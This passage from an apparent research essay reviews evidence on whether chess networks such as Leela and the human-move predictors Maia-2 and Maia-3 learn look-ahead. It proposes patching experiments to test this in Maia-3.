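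These failures make it harder to infer from a network's mistakes what it failed to represent. The networks trained on Stockfish's scores made blunders that a short search would have caught, but they may have represented the refutations and given them too little weight.

### Search-improved play as training data

All of this evidence comes from Leela networks, which learned from the results of tree searches. When a search found a sacrifice that wins three moves later, the training target put most of its weight on that sacrifice. A network that could reproduce part of that calculation would have had a lower training loss.

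Calculation is less useful to a network that predicts human moves than to one like Leela. The predictor's target is the move one person played, and many people would miss the sacrifice. If calculation changes only 5 to 15% of blitz moves, as estimated earlier, most of the training examples reward knowledge of habits and common patterns. Maia-3 also has only eight layers, whereas Leela's most important look-ahead head is in layer 12. A shallower network could do the same computation in earlier layers, but it would have fewer steps to do it in.

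There are also reasons to expect some look-ahead in a predictor. Strong players find sacrifices and avoid captures that lose a piece two moves later. With hundreds of millions of training positions, even a small improvement in predicting such moves could be worth learning. The Leela results show that a transformer can learn to look ahead in a single pass, but not that human games are enough to teach it.

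### What researchers have found in Maia-2 and Maia-3

Tang and colleagues used linear probes to study which human chess concepts Maia-2 represents. Concepts that depend on skill, such as the overall evaluation of the board, varied with the rating setting, while concepts that don't depend on skill stayed the same. This helps explain how one network can imitate players of different strengths. But a network can evaluate a board by recognition alone, and a probe for that evaluation doesn't show whether the network represents any particular future move.

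In *Playing Dumb*, retraining only Maia-2's last layer recovered many of the best moves that the network didn't predict for weak players. Perhaps Maia-2 finds a good move internally and then lowers the move's probability at low rating settings, somewhat as Leela drops solutions in its last layers. This would be correct for Maia-2, since weak players do miss those moves. However, the network could have found the moves by recognizing patterns rather than by looking ahead.

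*Chessformer* reports a preliminary search for interpretable features in Maia-3, with a method related to the one in the tracing study. Many of the features correspond to tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. These features are most active on the squares involved. To avoid picking only the clearest cases, the researchers published the first 20 features from each layer, in arbitrary order, out of a total of 8,192.

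Detecting a fork or pin that is already on the board requires no look-ahead. A feature that marks a square where a knight could give a fork next move would be closer to look-ahead, but it would still have to affect the network's choice of the current move. *Chessformer* doesn't test for this effect and calls for deeper analysis of how the network's attention supports planning.

Maia-3's attention is also designed to follow the geometry of the board. Over 30,000 positions, the part of its attention that comes from Geometric Attention Bias was fairly stable across positions (an average correlation of 0.77) but differed almost completely from square to square within a position. Heads that follow the moves of particular pieces would therefore be unsurprising in Maia-3 and would not by themselves be evidence of look-ahead. In Leela, the evidence of look-ahead came from cutting the links out of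 squares that a piece had not yet reached.

### A direct test in a human-move predictor

The papers that introduced Maia-2, Maia-3 and Allie report no direct test of whether these networks look ahead. Maia-3 would be the easiest to test, because it handles squares and moves much as Leela does and its code is public. Maia-2's attention layers and Allie don't have a token for each square, so the method of patching single squares would need substantial changes to work on either.

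Maia-3 normally receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one, so an altered position would need a plausible history. Jenner and colleagues solved this by briefly retraining Leela to play without the history. Researchers could do the same with Maia-3, or use a small version trained from the start on single positions.

The test positions should come from human games and include pairs like the two versions of the smothered mate. Researchers would patch the landing squares of later moves and measure the effect on the move people usually choose, whether or not it is best. In the version where the sacrifice fails, the important square should be f7, where the black queen captures the knight. An effect there would show that the network uses the opponent's refutation, a possibility the experiments on Leela barely tested.

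If a test found no look-ahead in a network trained to predict human moves, the result would be hard to interpret without a second network for comparison. The second network would have the same size and design and be trained on the same positions, but its targets would be the results of a tree search. If only the second network looked ahead, the human targets would be the likely reason. If neither did, the networks might be too small or the test too insensitive. Leela-CF could serve as a rough substitute for the second network, but it is more than twice as large as the largest Maia-3 and was trained on different games.

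With the rating setting, researchers could run a further test that is impossible with Leela, keeping the position fixed and changing the rating from 1100 to 2500. If a probe found the refutation equally well at both ratings, but patching it changed the prediction only at 2500, the network would be looking ahead for both players and using the result only for the stronger one. If the probe also failed at 1100, the look-ahead itself would depend on the rating.

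Even if researchers found look-ahead in selected positions, they would still need to measure how much it contributes to predicting human moves. They could cut the links that carry information back from future moves and count how many more human moves Maia-3 fails to match in ordinary games. They would need to compare this with the effect of cutting equally strong links elsewhere, since any damage to a network is likely to lower its accuracy. The loss of accuracy should be greatest for strong players and on moves that took them a long time.
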